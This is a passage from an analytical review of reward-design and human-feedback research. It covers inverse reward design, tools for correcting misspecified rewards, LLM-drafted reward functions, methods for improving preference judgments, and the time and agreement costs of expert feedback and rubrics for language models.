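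The racing results come from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game. Each method had to learn only one weight, for progress along the track, while the others stayed fixed. Soft-TAC set it to about 7, and cross-entropy set it to about 0.5. The resulting coefficients were almost the same, at 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, but the cars were seven seconds a lap slower with the cross-entropy weight. A program had labelled the pairs by lap time, so there were no human mistakes to ignore. Soft-TAC's advantage here came from ignoring correct labels that the reward function could not fit.

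In another experiment with the game, experts watched races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. With weights learned by Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents had about 24 collisions per race and the timid ones about one. The agents clearly learned different styles, but the researchers selected the versions of each agent that showed the intended style most strongly.

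The coefficients for the timid reward functions were negative, between −0.24 and −0.27. These functions ordered most of the experts' comparisons the wrong way round, yet they produced timid drivers. The paper does not explain this. Perhaps the fixed weights, which reward fast progress, gave aggressive races higher returns overall, while the large penalty for collisions still made a newly trained agent keep its distance.

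## What other tools help people write rewards faster or better?

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues tested with practitioners, scores a reward function on trajectories that somebody has already ranked, so it gives no information about situations those trajectories don't cover. Other tools address this problem by interpreting a written reward cautiously, splitting the writing into smaller jobs, finding situations where the reward fails, or having a language model write a draft.

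### Treating a written reward as evidence

Many experts' reward functions for the food-and-water task worked in one layout and failed in another. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should not follow a written reward literally, because the reward is good evidence only about what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, prefers that the robot travel on dirt, and never thinks of lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it has no reason to go around.

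In inverse reward design, a program first works out how the robot would behave under the written reward in the training environment. It then considers many candidates for the true reward and asks of each one how likely a designer who wanted it would have been to write this reward for this environment:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights for the true reward, w̃ is the set the designer wrote, and M is the training environment. φ̃ is the feature counts of the robot's behaviour under w̃ in M, such as the number of steps on grass, so w·φ̃ is the return of that behaviour under w. P(w) is the probability of w before the written reward is known, and β is the rationality coefficient, now applied to the designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential term over every reward function the designer could have written. The result, called the posterior, is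 the probability of each candidate given the written reward.

The following example of the calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the robot can take an eight-step dirt path or a six-step shortcut with four squares of grass, and each step subtracts 1 from the return. The designer can write a reward that leads to either route, and writes the one for the dirt path. If each grass square truly subtracts another 1, the dirt path has a return of −8 and the shortcut −10, so at β = 1 the designer would write this reward with a probability of 88%. If grass truly subtracts nothing extra, the shortcut's return is −6 and the probability is 12%. A program that started with even odds on these two possibilities now gives an 88% probability that grass squares lower the return.

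The true penalty for lava might be 0 or 100 per square. The training environment contains no lava, so the dirt path has the same return in both cases and the written reward is equally likely in both. The program therefore ends up with a fairly certain estimate for grass but the same odds for lava as it started with, even if the designer's function gives lava a weight of exactly zero.

Dividing by Z(w) stops the program from favouring candidates that give a high reward to everything. Such a candidate raises the returns of the robot's actual behaviour and all the alternatives by the same amount.

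A robot that plans by averaging over these probabilities can still act dangerously. If there is a 1% chance that lava carries a penalty of 100, its average penalty is 1, so a route that crosses one lava square to save three steps still looks worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidates from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them at each step. The robot then avoids lava if any candidate in the sample penalises it heavily enough. They acknowledge that it would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer had not mentioned.

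In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots received 50 noisy measurements of each square and no label for lava. But the researchers picked the rewards at random or set them by hand instead of asking people to write them, so the experiments show only that the method works when designers make the kind of error it assumes.

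The formula treats mistakes as random slips, with more serious ones being rarer, but real designers also make systematic mistakes. Many participants in the food-and-water study consistently neglected how rewards add up. Five of the 30 wrote a function that failed even in the easy layouts, so a program would have drawn false conclusions from the resulting behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left biased errors and studies with people to future work.

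### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A designer who wants one reward function for several environments often finds that a change that fixes the behaviour in one of them breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which only has to work there. A program then infers a common reward by multiplying the evidence from all of them:

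P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each factor after P(w) is the probability that a designer who wanted w would write that reward for that environment, as in inverse reward design. The robot plans with the average of the resulting candidates. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are unrelated. If the designer undervalues a fragile vase in all five environments, combining them only makes the program assign more probability to the wrong weight.

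The researchers compared this with the usual joint method in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which every participant used both methods. In one study, people set weights for types of terrain in five grids. In the other, they set weights for a simulated robot arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Participants saw the path a hidden true reward produces and moved sliders until the robot's path matched it. The researchers then measured regret in environments the participants had not seen, 100 of them in the grid study.

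| | Grid | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 60 |
| Order of the methods | Separate rewards always first | Balanced |
| Difference in time | F(1,30) = 4.61, p = 0.04 | F(1,59) = 10.97, p < 0.01 |
| Difference in regret | F(1,30) = 10.32, p < 0.01 | F(1,59) = 38.66, p < 0.0001 |

Separate rewards did better in all four comparisons. Across the two studies, people took 51.4% less time on average when writing separate rewards, and the robot had 69.8% less regret.

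The paper reports each study's average times and regret only in bar charts, without exact values. The time axes end at 800 seconds for the grid and 600 for the arm, so even the slower method averaged less than about 13 minutes on the grid and 10 on the arm. Halving the time would therefore save at most seven minutes.

The F values in the table compare the average difference with how much that difference varies from person to person, so we can use them to roughly estimate how many people benefited. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of participants in each study took longer with separate rewards, and about 28% in the grid study and 21% in the arm study ended up with higher regret. These estimates are not in the paper.

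Combining the studies also hides differences between them. In the grid study, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49 out of 7, an increase of 134%. The paper reports an average increase of 84.6% across the two studies, so the increase must have been much smaller for the robot arm.

Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards, so that the program treated them as evidence instead of taking them literally. Separate rewards still led to significantly lower regret in both studies, so the program's different treatment of the two kinds of reward can't be the only reason for the advantage. The fixed order in the grid study probably doesn't explain it either, since people used the joint method second and practice should have helped them with it.

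The study's main weakness is that participants copied a path they could see. A real designer has to decide what the robot should do and choose which environments to write rewards for. The study did not measure how long either takes.

### When dividing the work stops helping

Splitting a problem helps only if the parts are easier than the whole. Ratner and colleagues tested this in three more grid experiments, each with 80 people.

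One experiment varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each grid. Separate rewards worked better when a grid contained three or four types, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only the advantage in ease-of-use ratings was significant. When every grid contained all five types, people had to balance all the weights each time, and the methods performed about equally. They also performed about equally with only two types per grid, probably because the problem was then easy with either method.

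Another experiment varied the number of grids. People saved a significant amount of time with five grids, but not with three, seven or nine. Each extra environment needs its own reward, so writing them separately can eventually take more work than finding one reward that fits them all. The advantage in regret held across the whole range.

The third experiment varied how many reward functions would produce the right path. When very few did, writing a reward for even a single grid was hard, and writing separate rewards no longer led to significantly lower regret.

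Under these more varied conditions, separate rewards reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average. These are probably better estimates for an ordinary problem than 51.4% and 69.8%, because the researchers chose the original five grids so that none contained every type of terrain, and separate rewards work best on such grids.

### Finding the environments where a reward fails

Participants in the food-and-water study saw new layouts only by chance, so some may never have seen one where their reward failed. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program picks the next environment for the designer to look at.

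The program keeps 500 candidate reward functions that are consistent with what the designer has written so far. It then calculates how much the uncertainty would shrink if the designer wrote a new reward for each of 64 possible environments. Suppose the candidates differ only in how much room a car should leave around traffic cones. They all lead to the same drive on an empty road, so the designer's answer would reveal nothing. If there is a cone next to the target lane, the candidates lead to different drives, and the designer can say which is right. The current reward is also more likely to fail on the road with the cone.

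He and Dragan tested this with a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a highway. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than showing random environments or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Crowded roads were often less useful than they looked. In one proposed environment, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

The researchers also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Each session had four rounds of writing rewards per method, and the researchers counted how often the resulting drives broke any of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Drives produced by rewards written with the new method broke the rules least often on average, but the paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

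The experts also disliked some drives that broke none of the rules, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. A program that searches only for broken rules would miss these.

The paper says that the method speeds up reward design, but it measures speed in rounds and does not report how long the experts took. Each proposal took about four minutes to compute, which could cancel out the time saved by fewer rounds if the designer has to wait.

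Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, let people correct a reward without rewriting it. Their system, ITERS, trains an agent for a while and shows the user its ten highest-scoring trajectories. The user marks any unwanted part and explains the problem by pointing to a feature, an action or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week". The program makes 10,000 variations of each marked part, changing everything except what the explanation says is important. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user would mark a given piece of behaviour, and the agent then trains on a corrected reward:

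corrected reward = written reward − λ × predicted number of marks

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. (The paper prints a plus sign, but describes the correction as a penalty.)

One test used a grid where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking two squares to the goal has a return of −1, while turning on the spot forever has a return of 0, so the agent stayed where it was. The corrected reward has to penalize turning.

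The users in all the tests were simulated by a program that marked trajectories matching a fixed description of the fault and always gave the right explanation. It marked at most one trajectory per round in the grid task and every match in the other two tasks. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, is the number of rounds multiplied by ten trajectories.

| Task | Missing from the written reward | Rounds | Trajectories marked (average) | Trajectories to watch |
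|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Cost of turning | 50 | 3 | 500 |
| Highway driving | Cost of changing lanes | 50 | 123 | 500 |
| Managing a shop's stock | Cost of deliveries | 30 | 4 | 300 |

With enough correction, the agents in all three tasks behaved about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Gajcin and colleagues measure the user's effort by the number of trajectories marked, but a real user would have to watch trajectories to find the ones worth marking. At five seconds each, watching 500 trajectories takes about 42 minutes, whether the user marks three or 123. A person might stop earlier, but might also overlook faults or explain them wrongly. The researchers left a study with real users to future work.

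### Reward functions drafted by language models

In 2023, language models began to write entire reward functions. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the program code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. It then returned the best function to the model with a summary of how training had gone, and the model wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, trying up to 400 reward functions in total. By comparison, people in the food-and-water study tried about four reward functions in an hour.

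The paper states that Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, because it matches the 24 tasks on which the detailed results show Eureka's functions equaling or beating the experts' (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

Eureka also used the benchmark's true score to choose the best reward function in every round, an advantage that many designers lack. Driving, for example, has no agreed score, so somebody would have to write one or judge the agents by eye, which is the difficult part of specifying a reward. The experts' functions came with the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't include how long people took to write them.

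*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by using a model to turn written instructions into two reward functions, one for choosing the next subtask and one for how to carry it out. Qian and colleagues point out that a designer can write the reward for completing a task once and reuse it, but needs a new reward for each way people want the task done. Automatic drafts could therefore save the most work when many users want different behaviour. Their user study doesn't test this, because participants rated videos of trained agents and did not write rewards.

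Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *ERFSL* that their system needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the user's requirements, even when one of the weights started out wrong by a factor of 500. This measures how quickly the program corrects itself, not how much time the designer spends. Checking each round for ten minutes would take the designer 52 minutes on average, while checking only the final result might take ten.

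*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, says that having a model draft the reward function reduces the human effort of designing rewards. This is plausible, since the model writes the code and often tunes it too, but the comparisons with human experts described in the survey measure how well the reward functions work, not how much effort people spent on them. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that timed people writing rewards with and without a model's draft, or compared the accuracy of the results, though one may exist.

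An agent's performance doesn't show how much effort a drafted reward function saves, because the designer still has to describe the task, supply a score or watch the agent, and notice when the draft rewards something unintended. A longer description may not help much, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even an extremely detailed one often made no difference. Checking the draft could also take longer than checking a function the designer wrote, because the designer has to work out what each part is for.

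An experiment could measure the time saved directly by randomly assigning designers to work with or without a draft and timing everything from the first description of the task to the last check. The food-and-water task would be convenient because researchers can test whether each final reward function is valid in both the easy and hard layouts.

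## Do training, wording and extra information improve preference judgments?

People who compare behaviours can also get help. Programs that learn from comparisons often assume that people choose by partial return (the total reward within a clip) or by regret (its shortfall from the best possible behaviour), but neither rule predicted choices well in the delivery-van study. One solution is to look for a better rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse and changed how people choose, so that their answers would fit the rule. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training an agent on a reward learned from people's judgments.)

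### Displays, lessons and new questions

The experiments used the same delivery game as the earlier study. The researchers taught everyone the rewards, then asked each person to compare 35 to 50 pairs of short clips. A control group got no help, and each of the other groups got one of three kinds of help.

In the first experiment, the screen displayed the partial return or the regret of each clip. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.

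In the second, participants took a lesson in one of the two rules. The partial return lesson called that quantity the "score so far". The regret lesson used the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. This ranks two clips with the same starting point exactly as regret does. Participants calculated their quantity for three clips, then practised on 18 pairs. They got feedback on the last 12 pairs, and on the last six they also got warnings about mistakes, such as picking a van because it looked likely to score more later.

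In the third experiment, only the question differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to choose by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to choose by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers later ran two follow-ups. In one, people took the lesson in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. The other tested new questions in a town where tunnels send the van to a random place. This randomness makes a third rule possible, the change in expected return, which also gives a clip credit for good luck.

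In the table, agreement is the share of choices that match the clip favoured by the target rule. The last column compares the reward functions learned from each group's answers with those learned from the control group's.

| Help | Target rule | People (helped / control) | Agreement (control) | Agreement (helped) | Near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
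| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Lesson, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Lesson, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Lesson, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
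| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| New question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| New question, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

People were much easier to move towards partial return than towards regret, partly because people without help already agreed with regret on about 70% of choices in the lesson and question experiments. After a lesson in partial return, people agreed with that rule on 75.5% of choices, only about seven points above the control group's agreement with regret. A designer could therefore get most of this agreement without teaching anybody by using the regret model, though it needs more computing.

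The effect of the lessons is also hard to separate from the effect of wording, because people who took a lesson then answered a question such as "which path has the highest score so far?", and the control group answered a different one.

The statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. They treat every comparison as independent, although each group in the lesson experiment had only ten people, who gave about 50 answers each. Even if the comparisons were independent, the published percentages for the lesson in regret would give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, not the 0.0025 that the paper reports. These problems matter less for the lesson in partial return because the rise of 22 points is large.

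The experiment with numbers on the screen was bigger, but its control group appears to be the one from the earlier delivery study. Both control groups had 50 people over two rounds of data collection and 375 comparisons in the second round. If the researchers reused those data, people were not randomly assigned to the control group, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Better agreement does not guarantee a better reward

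Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested each learned reward as in the earlier study, by computing the best policy for it. They scored these policies on the true reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. The paper presents these results in graphs, without significance tests.

The lesson in partial return greatly increased agreement with the rule, but the learned rewards led to good driving less often than the control group's did. This is probably because comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether each move costs or earns money, a weakness that the earlier delivery study had found. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a trip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with answers supplied by a program, the partial-return model did better for every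 group. The paper concludes that all the lessons improved the learned rewards, but its summary table marks this one as a failure.

The lesson in regret did not increase agreement in the new game, and the regret question did not increase it in the ordinary town, yet both groups' answers produced good rewards more often than the control group's. With nine or ten people per group, chance could easily explain this. It may also be that a few important comparisons matter more than the overall rate of agreement.

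Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lesson in regret failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. Participants who had learned regret reported more difficulty focusing than those who had learned partial return, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 means "very difficult". They also rated their ability to work out the quantity they had learned lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0, so perhaps the calculation was too hard to repeat in an unfamiliar game. The control group's high agreement also left less room for improvement.

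### The time a lesson takes

The researchers set pay at 15 dollars an hour, based on the median time in a pilot study. They paid 7.50 dollars per session in the lesson experiment and 3.75 dollars in the question experiment, which implies sessions of about 30 and 15 minutes. The lesson therefore adds about 15 minutes per person, or 18 seconds for each of the 50 comparisons.

Those sessions also include people the researchers excluded, as in the earlier study, for failing a test of the rules or preferring a collision. This removed 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment. In the lesson experiment, it removed nine of the 19 people who learned partial return and nine of the 19 in the control group, but only one of the 11 who learned regret.

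The question experiment took 15 minutes for each of 60 participants, 27 of whom were usable, or about 33 minutes per usable participant. The group that learned regret took 30 minutes for each of 11 participants, ten of whom were usable, which is also about 33 minutes per usable participant. These per-participant times are calculated here and are not in the paper. If the lesson does prevent misunderstandings, excluding fewer participants may make up for the extra time it takes. But one group of 11 people is too small to be sure, and the lesson in partial return had no such benefit.

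### Do these methods change what people say they want?

The numbers on the screen came from the true reward function, which nobody has in a real project, since the purpose of asking people is to find it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept. A lesson in the same game has a milder version of the problem, because the feedback on practice answers depends on known rewards. A lesson in a different game avoids the problem, as does a new question. The last six rows of the table are therefore the relevant results for real projects, and in those rows only the two attempts to move people towards partial return clearly increased agreement.

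People taught to follow a rule may stop reporting what they actually prefer. The researchers reply that they change only how a person uses their reward function to choose between clips, not the function itself. They also argue that every interface influences answers, so leaving people without guidance doesn't reveal a purer preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently.

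This reply is reasonable as long as the program interprets the answers according to the question people answered. Somebody who follows the partial-return rule reports which van has earned more so far, which is useful evidence about rewards even if they think the other van drove better. But the answers become misleading if someone later treats them as judgments of overall quality. The participants' own ratings suggest that this could happen. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), their average agreement was 4.2 for the partial-return rule and 6.3 for the regret rule.

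The experiments also can't test the claim that a person's reward function stays the same, because everyone received the reward function at the start. A test would need people with their own preferences, such as how they like to be driven, and a way to measure those preferences before and after the lesson.

The lessons might also have worked by teaching people more about the game's rewards instead of a rule for choosing. The researchers reply that everyone had passed a test of the rules, and that a group with a better grasp of the rewards would fit both models best, which no group did. This is convincing for the partial return lesson, because that group's answers fit the regret model worse than the control group's did. It is less convincing for the regret lesson. That group's answers fit both models better than the control group's did, and almost all of its members passed the test. We would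 expect both results if the lesson had improved their understanding of the game.

### Asking which features matter

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to explain their choices in a mushroom-gathering game. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values.

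Suppose a person prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one and says they chose by colour. The program infers that weight did not matter and that the person should also prefer a light green mushroom to a heavy red one, so it adds this invented comparison to its data. If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the person mentions only one, the program can swap any combination of the other five between them, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons from a single answer.

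This can go wrong when people forget to mention a feature that matters to them. If someone leaves out smell, for example, 16 of the 31 invented comparisons have the smells swapped, and some of those may be wrong.

Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people through Prolific and put 12 in each of three groups. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared their individual features, and the third did both and described which features mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The researchers then trained reward models on the answers and measured how much probability each model assigned to the truly best mushroom.

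The models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features affected the reward. The paper shows this only in graphs. The result fits the method, because each irrelevant feature that a person leaves out lets the program invent more comparisons. But participants could look at the reward function while they answered, so they could read off which features mattered. The study doesn't show how well people can explain their own preferences, which is harder.

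The paper also gives no times in minutes, only tests of whether the groups differed. People who compared individual features took significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.03), but people who also described what mattered did not (p = 0.41). This is odd, because the last group appears to have done everything the feature-comparison group did. Perhaps they had to compare only the features they had named, or they happened to be faster.

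With 12 people per group, the study would miss a difference of one standard deviation about a quarter of the time, so it can't rule out a substantial increase in time. The test for the second group was one-sided, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The safest conclusion is that describing the important features didn't take dramatically longer.

### Showing people more revealing situations

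Some comparisons are uninformative however carefully people answer. If a robot is carrying coffee across a table and neither of the two paths being compared goes near the laptop, the person's choice can't show whether they want the robot to avoid laptops. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to rearrange the table before asking, so that the answer is more informative. He and Dragan's tool for car designers also searched for revealing situations, but it asked people to write rewards rather than compare two paths.

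Like He and Dragan's tool, the program keeps a set of candidate reward functions. It picks several that differ widely and works out the best path under each. It then searches for the arrangement of objects and pair of paths that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward function when a person compares the two paths.

Twenty-five people from a university campus tried this method and two others, with six comparisons per task for each method. The tasks involved a robot arm carrying coffee over a table and a delivery robot choosing a route through streets. One of the other methods generated random paths in random environments. The second kept the same environment and showed variations on the path that the program currently rated best.

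The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a wide range of possible situations. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives medians.

| | CRED | Random paths and environments | Current best path, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
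| Workload score | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Most of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but the one between CRED and random environments in the table task was not.

The better rewards may not mean that people judged more accurately, because a program can learn more from the same number of correct answers if the questions are better. The paper does not report how many answers were correct, but the ratings suggest that the choices felt easier.

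Participants also had to judge by an objective the researchers gave them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. In the street task, they knew that the robot should avoid asphalt and that crossing grass could waste energy. The "true" reward subtracted 5 per unit of asphalt and 2 per unit of grass, but participants didn't know these numbers, so they couldn't tell how many extra metres of grass were worth crossing to avoid a metre of asphalt. This may partly explain why the correlation was lower than in the table task.

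The paper does not report how long people took to answer or how long they waited for the next question. The wait may matter, since Tung and colleagues list the amount of computing the method requires as a limitation.

### What response time reveals

A program can also record how long each answer takes, which gives it extra information without asking people for anything more. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes this data as essentially free to collect and reports that it improved learning on benchmarks of preferences between images.

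The idea is that people choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The usual mathematical version is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and wanders at random, but tends to drift towards the better option. When it reaches a boundary at b or −b, the person chooses. If v is the difference in value between options A and B, then

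P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. The second, a standard result, adds information about the strength of a preference. When b = 1, people choose A 99.8% of the time if it is better by 3, and more than 99.99% of the time if it is better by 6. The choices are almost identical, but the average response time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17. In the driving example, everyone's choice of the parked car over the crash fitted penalties of 50 and 90 equally well. Under this model, response times could distinguish between the two penalties.

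Many datasets combine answers from anonymous people who want different things, and choices alone can give the wrong average preference for such a group. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to solve this problem.

For example, suppose that three-quarters of people slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer B (v = −2), again with b = 1. The average value of v is

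0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.125,

so B is better on average. But people choose A about 55% of the time, so a program that fits one reward to everybody's choices concludes that A is better. More answers won't correct this. Response times can, because the people who strongly prefer B answer in about half the time.

The method of Echenique and colleagues gives each answer a weight that depends on how quickly it came, and then averages the answers, counting A as positive and B as negative:

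estimated average of v = average of z × w(t)

Here z is 1 for A and −1 for B, t is the response time, and w is the weight. At b = 1, their formula gives a weight of 3 to an answer that takes 0.25 units of time, 1 to one that takes 0.5, about 0.15 to one that takes 1, and almost 0 to one that takes 2. They prove that, with the right boundary, this average is correct for any mix of preferences, even if each person answers only once. The boundary is normally unknown, so the program estimates it from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

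The researchers tested the method on simulated answers and on an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged the results, then checked how closely each method could reproduce that average from a random sample of anonymous choices. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportion.

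With choices alone, the similarity levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. With response times, it reached about 0.998 at 5,000 choices. The improvement was small because the similarity was already high with choices alone. The model also had only two weights to learn, for the amount of money and the delay. The method's advantage was much larger on the simulated data.

The guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that everyone decides as the drift-diffusion model describes and that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If the people who prefer B are just hastier, the program will overestimate the strength of their preference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary, and discuss adjustments for this and for the time people spend taking in the options before deciding.

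Accidental clicks are another risk, since the fastest answers have the most weight. Long texts may be the hardest case, because most of the response time would be spent reading and would depend on the text's length and the reader's speed. The standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so nobody can check this on them yet. Even so, the theoretical case for using response times is growing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that they let a model adapt to new people whose preferences it couldn't work out from choices alone.

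### Accuracy gained and time added

The table compares each kind of help with its control group or the closest alternative. When a cell has two numbers, they are for partial return and regret, or for the two robot tasks.

| Help | Accuracy gained | Time added for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 27 / 20 points of agreement | Not reported |
| Lesson, same game | 22 / 7 points of agreement | About 15 minutes |
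| Lesson, new game | 26 / 0 points of agreement | Not reported |
| New question | 10 / −1 points of agreement | Not reported, probably almost none |
| Describing important features | More accurate rewards (graphs only) | Not significant, minutes not reported |
| CRED instead of random environments | 0.22 / 0.21 in reward correlation | Not reported |
| Recording response time | About 0.004 in cosine similarity | None |

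The gains are on different scales, so the table can't show which method is best. The table also shows that researchers rarely report how long their methods take, even when they present the methods as ways to save human effort.

For a program that uses partial return, changing the question is the obvious first step because it costs almost nothing and produced nearly half the gain of a lesson. A lesson makes more sense for people who will answer many questions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so at that rate a person could give 180 to 300 more answers in the 15 minutes a lesson takes. Those extra answers may help more than the lesson if the only problem is random slips, but they won't correct a consistent mismatch between people's judgments and the rule that the program assumes.

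## What does expert feedback on language models cost, and how far do experts agree?

In the robot and game studies, people could compare two clips in a few seconds. Feedback on a language model can take far longer, because its answers may be legal memos, medical notes or research reports that only a specialist can check. Experts mainly specify what they want by comparing answers to the same request and picking the better one, or by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring each answer. Developers can use both methods to train and test models, and the best-documented costs come from tests.

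### Comparing long answers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have answered at least 720 questions about robot clips in that time.

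Graders made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, that is about a year of full-time work for each model, although experts who rank several pieces of work together may need less time. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports almost the same rate. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Since guessing would produce 50% agreement, researchers often report kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

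kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.43

The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but this is too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, so they split two to one on the rest. A model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen expert on

0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3 ≈ 86%

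of the pairs. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it has more room to improve than the paper suggests.

### Writing a rubric

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, collected 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria for judging the answers. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second worked through revisions with the first, and a third made final changes. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0):

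score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has two desirable features with weights of 5 and 3, and an error with a weight of −4. An answer that has the first feature, earns half credit for the second and makes the error scores (5 + 1.5 − 4) / 8, or 31%. Without the error, it scores 81%.

Writing a rubric is much like writing a reward function, and adding up the weights can go wrong in the same way. Sharma and colleagues reserve weights of 4 and 5 for criteria that an answer must meet to avoid being fundamentally flawed. But if the positive weights total 80, an answer that fails only one criterion of weight 5 still scores 94%.

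*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics reflect the judgment of the clinicians who wrote them. Twenty clinicians reviewed medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded appointments. For each case, the clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if an AI judge using it scored the best note above the worst in all three rounds of scoring.

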